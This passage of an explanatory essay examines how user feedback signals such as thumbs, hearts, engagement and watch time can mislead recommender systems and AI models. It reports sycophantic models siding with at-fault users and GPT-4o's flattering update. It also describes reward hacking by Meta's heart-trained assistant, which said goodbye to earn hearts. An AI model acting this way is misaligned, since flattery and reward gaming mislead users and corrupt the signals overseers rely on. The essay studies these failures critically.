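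The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 conversations. The improvements were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on AlpacaEval and from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent on an instruction-following test. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and coding tasks.

### Are the complaints noisy, or the tests?

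The disappointing results could mean that users' comments are a poor guide, or that researchers' tests miss the improvement. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue for the second. They planted errors in good replies, for instance by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete all users instead of only the inactive ones. They asked models to improve the replies, with or without a simulated user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6 per cent of the errors with the complaint and 86.3 per cent without it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 77.9 and 42.7 per cent.

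When given complaints from real conversations, the larger model addressed 89 per cent of the problems, compared with 70 per cent without the complaints. The smaller model addressed 53 per cent, compared with 26 per cent without them. Yet AI judges often chose the replies that still had the problem. For planted errors that the larger model fixed only when it was given the complaint, a stronger model comparing the two versions chose the corrected one 54.6 per cent of the time. On real conversations, it chose the corrected version 34 per cent of the time.

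The results for planted errors are more convincing, because an AI model also decided whether each problem had been fixed, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with human checkers' verdicts. A judge may also have good reason to ignore some complaints. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe wasn't faulty, and the next person to ask may want one with cheese. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model pick out the comments that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9 per cent qualified. The rest might help an assistant that remembers the user who made them, but could make a shared model worse for others.

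Liu and colleagues had found a similar effect. When a reward model was given only the original request, it scored the reply revised in light of the complaint above a fresh one just 19 per cent of the time. When it was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48 per cent, still just under half. The choice of test therefore explains part of the two teams' disagreement, though probably not all of it.

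### Accepted code

Coding tools get a particularly clear signal, because a programmer who sees a suggestion either accepts it or keeps typing, but the developer still has to decide how to score it. If training rewards only the acceptance rate, the tool can do well by suggesting mostly closing brackets, which almost everybody accepts. If it rewards the number of acceptances and ignores rejections, the tool will interrupt constantly.

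One solution is to score both acceptances and rejections. Suppose an accepted suggestion scores 3 points, a rejected one scores −1, and making no suggestion scores 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion scores 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 points on average. This average is above 0 only when p is above 25 per cent, and the developer can raise that threshold by increasing the penalty for rejections.

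Acceptance has the same weakness as a click on a video, since the programmer often accepts code before running it. A tool that learned only from acceptances could favour code that looks right at a glance. But the tool's developer can also check whether the code is still there an hour later, how much of it the programmer has changed, and whether it passes the project's tests. Using these later signals would be like YouTube's move from clicks to watch time. These signals can still mislead, because a programmer may delete good code when the plan changes, or keep bad code that nobody has tested.

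### When the user leaves after one answer

Many conversations end after a single reply. The user may have left because the answer solved the problem, because she gave up, or because she believed a wrong answer. A man who asks whether he can take two medicines together and gets a confident but mistaken yes will leave as contentedly as if the answer had been correct.

Recommender methods don't help much in interpreting what users do after an assistant answers. Meta's team for chat characters treated continuing the conversation as a good sign, which is reasonable when people come for company, but a person with a question about a tax form often continues because the first answer didn't work. In search, Joachims and colleagues found that clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64 when the results were worse, so leaving without a click was partly a sign of failure, but satisfied users of an assistant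 also leave.

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a question:

| Reply | People who get it | Share who leave after it | People who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 80% | 560 |
| Plainly bad | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Wrong but convincing | 100 | 80% | 80 |

Of the 720 people who leave, 560 (78 per cent) got a correct answer, compared with 70 per cent of everyone who asked. Leaving is therefore weak evidence of success. But people leave equally often after a correct answer and a convincing mistake, so leaving can't be used to tell them apart. If an update made half of the plainly bad replies convincing without making them correct, 760 people would leave instead of 720. A developer who counted departures as successes would see an improvement, even though the number of people who got a correct answer hadn't increased.

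One option is to leave out conversations that have only one question and one reply. Kleine Buening and colleagues dropped about 6,000 of these from an initial set of about 20,000 conversations, because their method needs a next message. This avoids mislabelling them, but the model then learns only from people who sent another message.

Meta's researchers summarised each person's tastes from earlier conversations, had the model write 64 replies to a request, and used a reward model to pick the ones that best and worst suited that person. An AI judge found that replies from the resulting model matched the user's tastes better than ChatGPT's in 61.0 per cent of cases, compared with 52.7 per cent when the reward model ignored those tastes. This method can teach an assistant that someone likes answers with plenty of statistics, but not whether the statistics are right.

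Later events can sometimes show whether an answer worked. If the user returns the next day with the same question, the first answer probably failed. A developer could also ask a random sample of users, a few days later, whether the answer had worked. That would separate many of the people who gave up from those who got what they needed. But anyone who still believes a wrong answer will say that it worked, so experts would also have to check some of the assistant's answers.

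## Engagement, satisfaction and a person's interests

A user who believes a wrong answer may give the developer only positive signals, even though the user is worse off. Platforms have a similar problem when people spend hours on a feed and later wish they had closed it. Both are problems of validity, which is whether a signal measures what the company thinks it measures.

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister over a cancelled holiday. That evening a video app shows her a clip about selfish relatives, and she watches similar clips until one in the morning. A company could want to know any of five things about her:

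| | In this example | How a company could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | She watches for three hours and leaves two comments | From its logs, the same night |
| Retention | She opens the app on most evenings that month | From its logs, after weeks or months |
| Satisfaction stated now | Straight after a clip, she says it was worth her time | From a thumb or a short survey |
| Endorsement on reflection | A month later, she wishes she had spent those evenings differently | By asking her again later |
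| Welfare | She is short of sleep and has lost touch with her sister | Only indirectly, for example with well-being questionnaires |

Engagement, satisfaction and welfare can diverge in other ways too. A man may be delighted with a clear answer about his tax form and have no reason to return for a year. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for her, and on most accounts she can be mistaken about it. If the woman never learns that her sister tried to apologise, she might look back with approval on the evenings that helped to end the relationship.

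### The argument for maximising engagement

Platforms that rank by engagement can defend it with a simple argument:

1. People spend time on things they value, and more time on things they value more.
2. A platform's logs record how people spend their time.
3. A platform should show people what they value.
4. Therefore, it should show them whatever they will spend the most time on.

The first premise rests on what economists call revealed preference. Watching a video takes up part of a person's evening, while ticking a box in a survey takes a second, so behaviour may be the more reliable signal of what people want. Logs also include people who never rate anything, and a company that relies on them doesn't have to decide what is good for its users.

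Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) reject the first premise in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a party host whose guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that somebody would move it out of reach. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

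### A user with two selves

Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, who see one item after another. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self, until that self has had enough. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability q. Every item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere.

The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The item appeals to this self with probability p, and when it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

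A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1 / (1 − q) items on average, and the reflective self gains v − W from each. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self carries on for another p / (1 − p) items on average, each at a loss of W. Adding the phases gives:

items watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

value of the visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

If the value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results for four feeds:

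| Feed | q | p | Items watched | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Much more moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

An experiment that measured session length would find about the same result for the second and third feeds, although the second doubles the value of a visit and the third nearly eliminates it. If the company made the third feed even slightly more moreish, the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

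Moreish content isn't always bad in the model, because it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.4p, and q stays at 0.90. The value of a visit then rises from 10 to a peak of 11 when p is 0.5, where the user watches 11 items. Beyond that point, the value falls to zero while the number of items keeps rising to almost 24. A company that looks only at session lengths therefore can't tell when making content more moreish starts to reduce the value of a visit.

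The model assumes a company that cares only about its users' good, so the pursuit of advertising revenue can't explain the failure. The company fails because it infers preferences from behaviour alone. Measuring retention would help somewhat, since people in the model return only if a visit is worth more than nothing. But they return to the third feed just as they do to the second, so retention doesn't distinguish the two. The model also optimistically assumes that the reflective self correctly predicts how a visit will go. A person who tells herself every evening that she will watch for ten minutes may keep returning to a feed that makes her worse off.

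Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement and value can separate, but whether they do so on real platforms depends on evidence.

### Feeds with and without ranking

Platforms have good evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes people use them more. They usually test it against a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Cunningham and colleagues collected several results. In 2018, Facebook users with a partly chronological feed spent 3 per cent less time on the site after ten days, and their time spent was still falling when the test ended. In 2020, a similar change reduced time spent by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day.

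Several platforms told the workshop that retention was also lower with chronological feeds and stayed lower for months or years. These tests don't isolate the effect of engagement, because the ordinary feeds also used quality scores and other rules. But the differences are large and are the best support for the argument above. The simplest explanation is that people use the ranked feed more because they like it better.

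The ranking may also change the people who use it. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased users' engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. If a feed can change people's opinions, their later approval of what it showed them isn't fully independent evidence in its favour.

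### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked people whether they wanted what Twitter's algorithm chose for them. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis. In February 2023, 806 people in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and covered the page so they couldn't read it yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

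Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. They said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, what emotions its author was expressing, and how it made them feel. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
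| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

The differences in what people wanted are small. If the answers followed a bell curve, a person would prefer a random political tweet from the algorithm to a random one from the chronological timeline about 45 times in 100. For tweets of all kinds, they would prefer the algorithm's tweet about 52 times in 100.

The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left readers feeling worse about that side. The researchers had expected the algorithm to favour tweets that made people happier and less angry, since Twitter wants them to return, but its tweets made readers feel every emotion more strongly, including both happiness and anger.

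Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed. But those experiments measured time on the whole feed, and participants in the audit slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. The audit is therefore evidence that engagement is a poor guide to which political tweets people want, not that it is a poor guide in general. Mark Zuckerberg described a similar pattern on Facebook in 2018, writing that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking its rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

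Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's feed, and expressed less hostility between political sides. But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the side the reader opposed. The new feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other.

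This complicates the idea that impulsive clicking causes one-sided feeds, because people's choices were also one-sided when they were asked to judge each tweet. The small pool of twenty tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked, may have exaggerated the effect. Readers might welcome civil tweets from their opponents, but the pool may have included few. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

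The study looked only at the top of each person's feed, at one point in time. Its participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They judged each tweet just after reading it, so the study doesn't show what they would have said about their feeds a month later.

### Results that reverse after months

A company normally tests a change to its ranking for a week or two. To measure later effects, it can withhold the change from a random group of users for much longer. Engineers call this a holdout.

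Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment at Facebook in which a group of users got a feed with fewer of the company's quality measures. The measures against clickbait and against pages built to carry advertisements made the most difference. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most metrics and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active.

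YouTube had a similar result when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5 per cent lower after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the group without the change. A company that judged either change by its first few weeks would have made the wrong choice even by its own commercial standards.

One explanation is that people need time to notice that a feed has become worse and to change their habits. A user who clicks on a misleading headline has engaged with it, but after fifty such headlines she may open the app less often. This supports a version of the argument for engagement in which the platform maximises retention over a year or more. YouTube moved in that direction when it shifted from clicks to watch time.

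The evidence for such reversals is thin, though. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for Facebook's two-year decline, and the YouTube result comes from one of the company's executives. Companies also have more reason to publicise cases where better quality was good for business. And people may keep returning out of habit, or because their friends are there, without endorsing the time they spend.

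### Satisfaction surveys and well-being

Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube ranks videos partly by predicting how viewers would answer its surveys. YouTube also asks viewers about whole visits. In one 2023 survey, viewers could report that their home page had too many clickbait videos, too many spoilers or too few new channels.

Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this. Surveys seem to help platforms choose between posts, but that does not show that people's lives go better as a result.

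Overall satisfaction is hard to change. In 2018 Facebook made one of its largest changes to the feed, which began to favour what the company called "meaningful social interactions". The number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2 per cent, but well-being again didn't change measurably.

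Changes to ranking typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 in each group for an effect of 0.01. An ordinary test of a new ranking formula is therefore unlikely to show whether it makes people's lives better or worse.

These null results don't show that feeds are harmless. An average effect of 1 per cent could come from an effect of 10 per cent on a tenth of users, such as people with eating disorders who see many diet videos. The experiments also compare one version of a feed with another, and both may have much the same effect on a person's life. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people stopped using social media. They didn't become less happy on the whole, and some became happier, which suggests that the hours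 they had spent on it didn't measure its value to them.

Narrower aims have worked better. For instance, platforms can reduce the unwanted messages teenagers get from strangers and measure the result by asking teenagers how often they get such messages.

### Which Claude conversations get a thumbs-up

The woman might take her quarrel to an AI assistant instead of a video app. The assistant could assure her that her sister is a narcissist, tell her that she must cut off contact, or write an angry message for her to send. Sharma and colleagues would class these as risks of distorting her beliefs, value judgements and actions. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they can rarely tell from a log what the person values or what she did next.

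Such cases are a small share of conversations with Claude. Of about 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 carried a severe risk to the user's beliefs. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three kinds.

To see how users felt about these conversations, the researchers had a Claude model classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all rated conversations. This held for all three kinds of risk and was consistent across topics, so it can't simply be that people rate personal conversations more kindly than code.

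The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then said things like "it wasn't me". Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own. This fits the distinction between satisfaction stated now and endorsement on reflection, but the low ratings are partly a result of the method. The researchers identified many of these cases by the user's regret, and someone who has just expressed it is unlikely to press thumbs-up.

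Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Some had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies and acted on those beliefs, for example by ending relationships, and most showed no regret. Asking such people again a month later might not reveal the problem, because they may still endorse the conversation that misled them, so a developer would need to check whether the belief is true.

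This evidence is limited because the ratings came only from users who chose to give them, and each rating covered a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful replies. A conversation with the potential for harm may also have done none. Someone who asks for help writing to a difficult relative may rate a well-written message highly because it was what she needed. The result shows that developers can't rely on thumbs to flag these conversations, but not that users like being misled.

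Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour risky replies. They wrote 3,600 conversations with a language model's help and kept the 360 most likely to draw out such replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and they selected the one scored highest by a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reward model's scores have more influence on the selected reply when there are more replies to choose from, so if it favoured risky replies, their share of the selections would have risen with the number of replies.

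The share barely changed, so this reward model didn't favor risky replies as clearly as the thumbs alone would suggest, but it didn't steer Claude away from them either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the replies was sometimes inconsistent, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Unlike the Claude logs, experiments can give similar people different replies. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's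 side in 51 per cent of cases on average.

In two experiments, about 1,600 people imagined being the poster in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the supportive chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The critical one had the opposite instructions.

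The table shows how ratings after the supportive replies differed from ratings after the critical ones. The first two rows are in points on a seven-point scale:

| | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | about 9 to 15% higher | 9% higher |

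People also trusted the supportive model more and, in the real conflicts, were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. In messages to the other person in the imagined conflict, 75 per cent of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a supportive one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered their opinion of it but didn't make it less persuasive. Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral didn't affect how they judged the conflict either.

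The experiments compared supportive replies with critical ones and had no neutral reply, so they can't separate the harm of flattery from the effect of being criticized. This matters most for the real conflicts, where the critical chatbot had to disapprove of everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong and so had good reason to give it a low rating. The imagined conflicts are better evidence because the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, though its judgment could have been wrong.

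People gave all their answers, including their stated intentions, within minutes of the conversation. Nobody checked whether they later apologised or went back to the chatbot. Their preference for the supportive replies was also fairly small, at about half a point out of seven for quality in the live chats. But a consistent difference of that size could affect an assistant if its developer collected many ratings.

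### The charge of paternalism

A developer that withholds supportive advice people like and come back for seems to be putting its own judgement above theirs. The same objection applies to the two-selves model. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, an assumption that is open to doubt. People may say in a survey that they want documentaries because they think they ought to, yet get more out of watching a sitcom. A company that can define its users' true interests may also define them to suit itself.

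Sharma and colleagues share part of this concern. They argue that an AI that substitutes its own values for the user's can disempower people even if it means well. They also don't consider deference harmful in itself, since people sensibly defer to doctors. In its account of the study, Anthropic points out that the users were not passive victims, because they asked questions like "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answers with little resistance.

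However, a platform that ranks by engagement can override its users' wishes too. Twitter's algorithm chose political tweets that people said they wanted less than the ones they would have seen without it. Giving more weight to their answers would follow their stated wishes more closely. When a person's evening and morning preferences conflict, the app could let her set a time limit in the morning that applies at night. Few people use such settings, so the company still has to choose a default, and time spent is only one possible basis for that choice.

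Good advice depends partly on what the person asked for. If the woman asks an assistant whether she treated her sister unfairly, she presumably wants to know. A flattering reply then fails by her own standard, even if she likes it and never learns that it was flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the supportive model as "objective" or "fair", which suggests that some of them valued it for a quality it didn't have. An assistant that mentions how the quarrel might have looked to her sister leaves her free to conclude that she was right. But insisting that she make up with her sister would be paternalistic, and so would withholding sympathy when she has said that sympathy is all she wants.

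The charge is strongest when people would endorse a preference on reflection and a company still thinks it knows better. After reading tweets from their political opponents, many of the Twitter users said they wanted fewer of them. A platform that showed them more anyway might have a good reason, such as the effect of one-sided feeds on elections. But that reason concerns other people's interests, and the platform would have to argue for it openly instead of claiming to know what its users really want.

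## What happens when the signal becomes the training target

A thumbs-up is an imperfect sign that a reply helped the user, but developers can still learn something from reading the ratings. Training an assistant to earn more thumbs-ups is riskier, because training favours anything that raises the number, whether or not it helps the user. Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so far that it keeps rising while what it was meant to measure stalls or falls.

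This can happen in four ways. A system may pick items that scored well by luck. It may exploit something that tends to accompany quality without causing it. Content creators may adapt to the formula. Or the system may change the person rating the items. There is some evidence of all four in recommender systems, though the evidence for the last is thin.

### High scores that are partly luck

Suppose the true quality of videos has a standard deviation of one point, and a service measures each video's quality with an error of the same size. If the service promotes the highest-scoring of 100 videos, that video will score about 3.5 points above average. Its true quality will typically be only about 1.8 points above average, and the rest of its score will be measurement error. Selection still helps here, since higher-scoring videos are better on average. It can stop helping if a few videos have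 enormous errors, because searching through more videos then mostly finds larger errors.

A ranking formula can allow for this by giving less weight to noisy signals. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, model a recommender that has to put the better of two items first. They call a behaviour value-faithful if people do it much more often with the better item. A behaviour is noisy if the software's predictions of it vary a lot, for instance because it has few past examples to learn from. The best weight for the user is then proportional to a simple ratio:

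weight ∝ value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction

For example, suppose likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.4, while clicks have a value-faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.1. The formula gives clicks twice the weight of likes, although they are half as faithful. In the model, the recommender then puts the better item first 74 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent if the weights reflect faithfulness alone and 67 per cent if it uses only likes or only clicks.

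Milli and her co-authors tested the formula on data about roughly 70 million links shared on Facebook. They assumed a "love" reaction was worth one unit of value and every other reaction was worth its correlation with "love". They then ranked each month's popular links using weights from the month before. Weights that allowed for noise produced more value than either weights that ignored it or Facebook's own weights. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better websites, although the formula was not designed to achieve either. No users saw these rankings, and equating value with love reactions is a large assumption, but the test suggests that ignoring noise makes rankings less valuable.

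In the model, producers can also inflate a behaviour, for instance by writing clickbait titles to get clicks. This doesn't affect which weights are best for the user. Inflating is equally hard for both producers, so they put in equal effort, the effects cancel out, and the ranking stays the same. Only the producers lose, by wasting effort, so for their sake the platform should favour behaviours that are hard to inflate. The result depends on the assumption that chasing the formula doesn't make the content worse, but Facebook's experience suggests that it does.

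### Facebook's points for comments and reactions

Facebook announced its switch to "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, gave a friend asking for advice as an example of a post it would favour. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes the points system behind the change, based on internal documents:

| Interaction | Points |
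|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Comment, message or reshare with at least about five words | 30 |

Facebook multiplied the total by 0.5 if the people interacting merely belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. It worked out these numbers in little more than a month, using a survey and experiments. The survey asked over 69,000 people which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Facebook used the experiments to predict how much more people would post if they received extra likes or comments. Neither the survey nor the experiments measured whether readers were glad to have seen a post.

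Suppose a holiday photo gets 100 likes and two long comments from friends, for 160 points. A post attacking a politician gets 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 20 long comments, for 710 points. Even if all of those came from strangers, the post would score 213, still more than the photo. Long comments often accompany valuable conversations, but they also accompany quarrels, and the formula scored both the same way. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook about this. One of the site's most successful posts was a list about the faults of white people, which received 16,000 comments, many criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it.

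Producers adapted to the change. In 2019, Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its share of negative posts had risen from 50 to 80 per cent because of it. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and it suited them to blame Facebook. But BuzzFeed independently described the same pressure, and an internal analysis found that posts linking to popular publishers got more clicks when the comments were more negative. Mosseri had promised to demote posts that goaded people into commenting, but a post can provoke an argument without asking for comments.

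Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed a decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But in its repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that pursuing the points no longer made people open Facebook more often.

The surveys seem to conflict with the small rise in highly satisfied users that Cunningham and colleagues reported for the same change. One possible explanation is that an experiment compares people who have the new ranking with people who don't, but publishers write for both groups. If posts became angrier, both groups would have seen them, and the comparison would have missed that part of the harm.

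Facebook also found the points hard to give up. It boosted posts that it expected long chains of people to reshare or comment on. In 2020 it removed this boost for civic and health posts, after early tests showed that doing so reduced false content. When staff proposed removing it more widely, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but, according to a memo, not to launching it "if there was a material tradeoff" with the points.

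### The angry reaction

Starting in 2017, Facebook counted every emoji reaction as five likes because it assumed that choosing one took more effort and showed stronger feeling. The company's data scientists later confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized by Nieman Lab (2021). Facebook first cut the weight of "angry" to 1.5 and then, in late 2020, to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

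Reason (2021) objected that critics had left out the "love" reaction, which had the same weight and got about 11 billion clicks a week, compared with 429 million for "angry". This is a fair point about the feed as a whole, since the extra weight must have promoted far more affectionate posts than angry ones. But the totals don't separate out political posts, where anger may be the most common reaction. The effect of removing the weight on "angry" is better evidence, and it suggests Facebook had gained nothing measurable from rewarding anger.

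### Feedback loops

A feedback loop arises when a system's choices affect the data it later learns from. Some loops die out. In the joke experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues, people's ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for every star of error in the displayed prediction. If a recommender overestimated a joke by one star and then retrained only on such ratings, its next estimate would be 0.35 stars too high, and the one after that 0.12.

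Other loops sustain themselves. Suppose a radio service always recommends whichever of two equally good songs has more plays. The song that gets ahead by chance will stay ahead, because listeners never hear the other one. LaunchCast's listeners, for example, seldom heard the songs they hated, so the service got few ratings that could have corrected a mistake about those songs. Playing some songs at random breaks this kind of loop.

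A system could also raise its scores by changing what people want. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Carroll and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans showing that recommenders trained to maximise feedback have an incentive to influence their users. Evidence from real platforms is weaker. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in political opinions on X, but this doesn't show that the software had learned to change its users because doing so increased later engagement.

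### Meta trains an assistant to earn hearts

Meta's experiment with hearts is unusually informative because the company varied the weight on a user signal and measured what happened. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were more strongly correlated with retention than thumbs-up were. Each extra ten percentage points of thumbs-down was associated with 7 per cent lower odds of staying. These are correlations, and someone who already likes the assistant may both give hearts and come back, so increasing the number of hearts wouldn't necessarily make more people stay.

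The team trained its heart-predicting reward model on a million examples, oversampling hearts so that they made up a tenth of the data. To check the model, they used it to score replies from ten earlier versions of the assistant to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with how often it had received hearts in live use. The correlation was 0.95. But none of those versions had been trained on the score, so the check couldn't show whether the score would remain accurate once the assistant was trained to raise it.

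They then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, as judged by reward models that had learned from annotators, and they differed only in the weight on hearts. At least a million prompts from real users went to each:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in live use | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
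| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward model's predictions held up fairly well under training. When the predicted chance of a heart rose by 18 per cent, actual hearts rose by 9.7 per cent, and when it rose by 33 per cent, they rose by 28 per cent. The 9.7 per cent estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 per cent. Meta trained for more hearts and got them, so any failure lay in how well hearts measured satisfaction.

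Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent in the 0.1 version and 16 per cent in the 0.3 version, but percentages of a reward model's score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. The gaps between scores are easier to interpret. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.07 means an annotator would prefer the original model's reply to the 0.1 version's about 52 per cent of the time. For the 0.3 version, the gap of 0.25 gives 56 per cent, which is a noticeable but limited loss.

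The assistant said "bye" more often because people tend to give hearts at the end of a chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. Conversations that were ending well produced both the goodbyes and the hearts, but the reward model learned only the correlation between them. Engineers call this kind of behavior reward hacking. When users typed gibberish, the 0.3 version sometimes replied to each message with another goodbye. In one example, a user greeted the assistant and it answered that it had been nice chatting.

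Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the 0.3 version, but the 0.1 version also said "bye" almost three times as often as the original, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The smaller weight seems to have produced a milder form of the same behavior.

The goodbyes probably account for little of the 28 per cent gain in hearts. If an extra 2.1 per cent of messages contained "bye" and each was twice as likely to get a heart, hearts would rise by about 2 per cent. The assistant's tone changed more broadly, with more cheerful replies and exclamation marks, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, so it is very unlikely to have made the assistant more accurate. Some users may have just enjoyed the warmer tone. The live test counted hearts,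 which don't measure whether users were also better off.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Meta's assistant became too cheerful in an experiment, but OpenAI released a sycophantic model to everyone. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when somebody mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

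Besides the new reward signal from users' thumbs, the update changed the model's memory and how recent its data was. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed. The Times reports that staff who investigated blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

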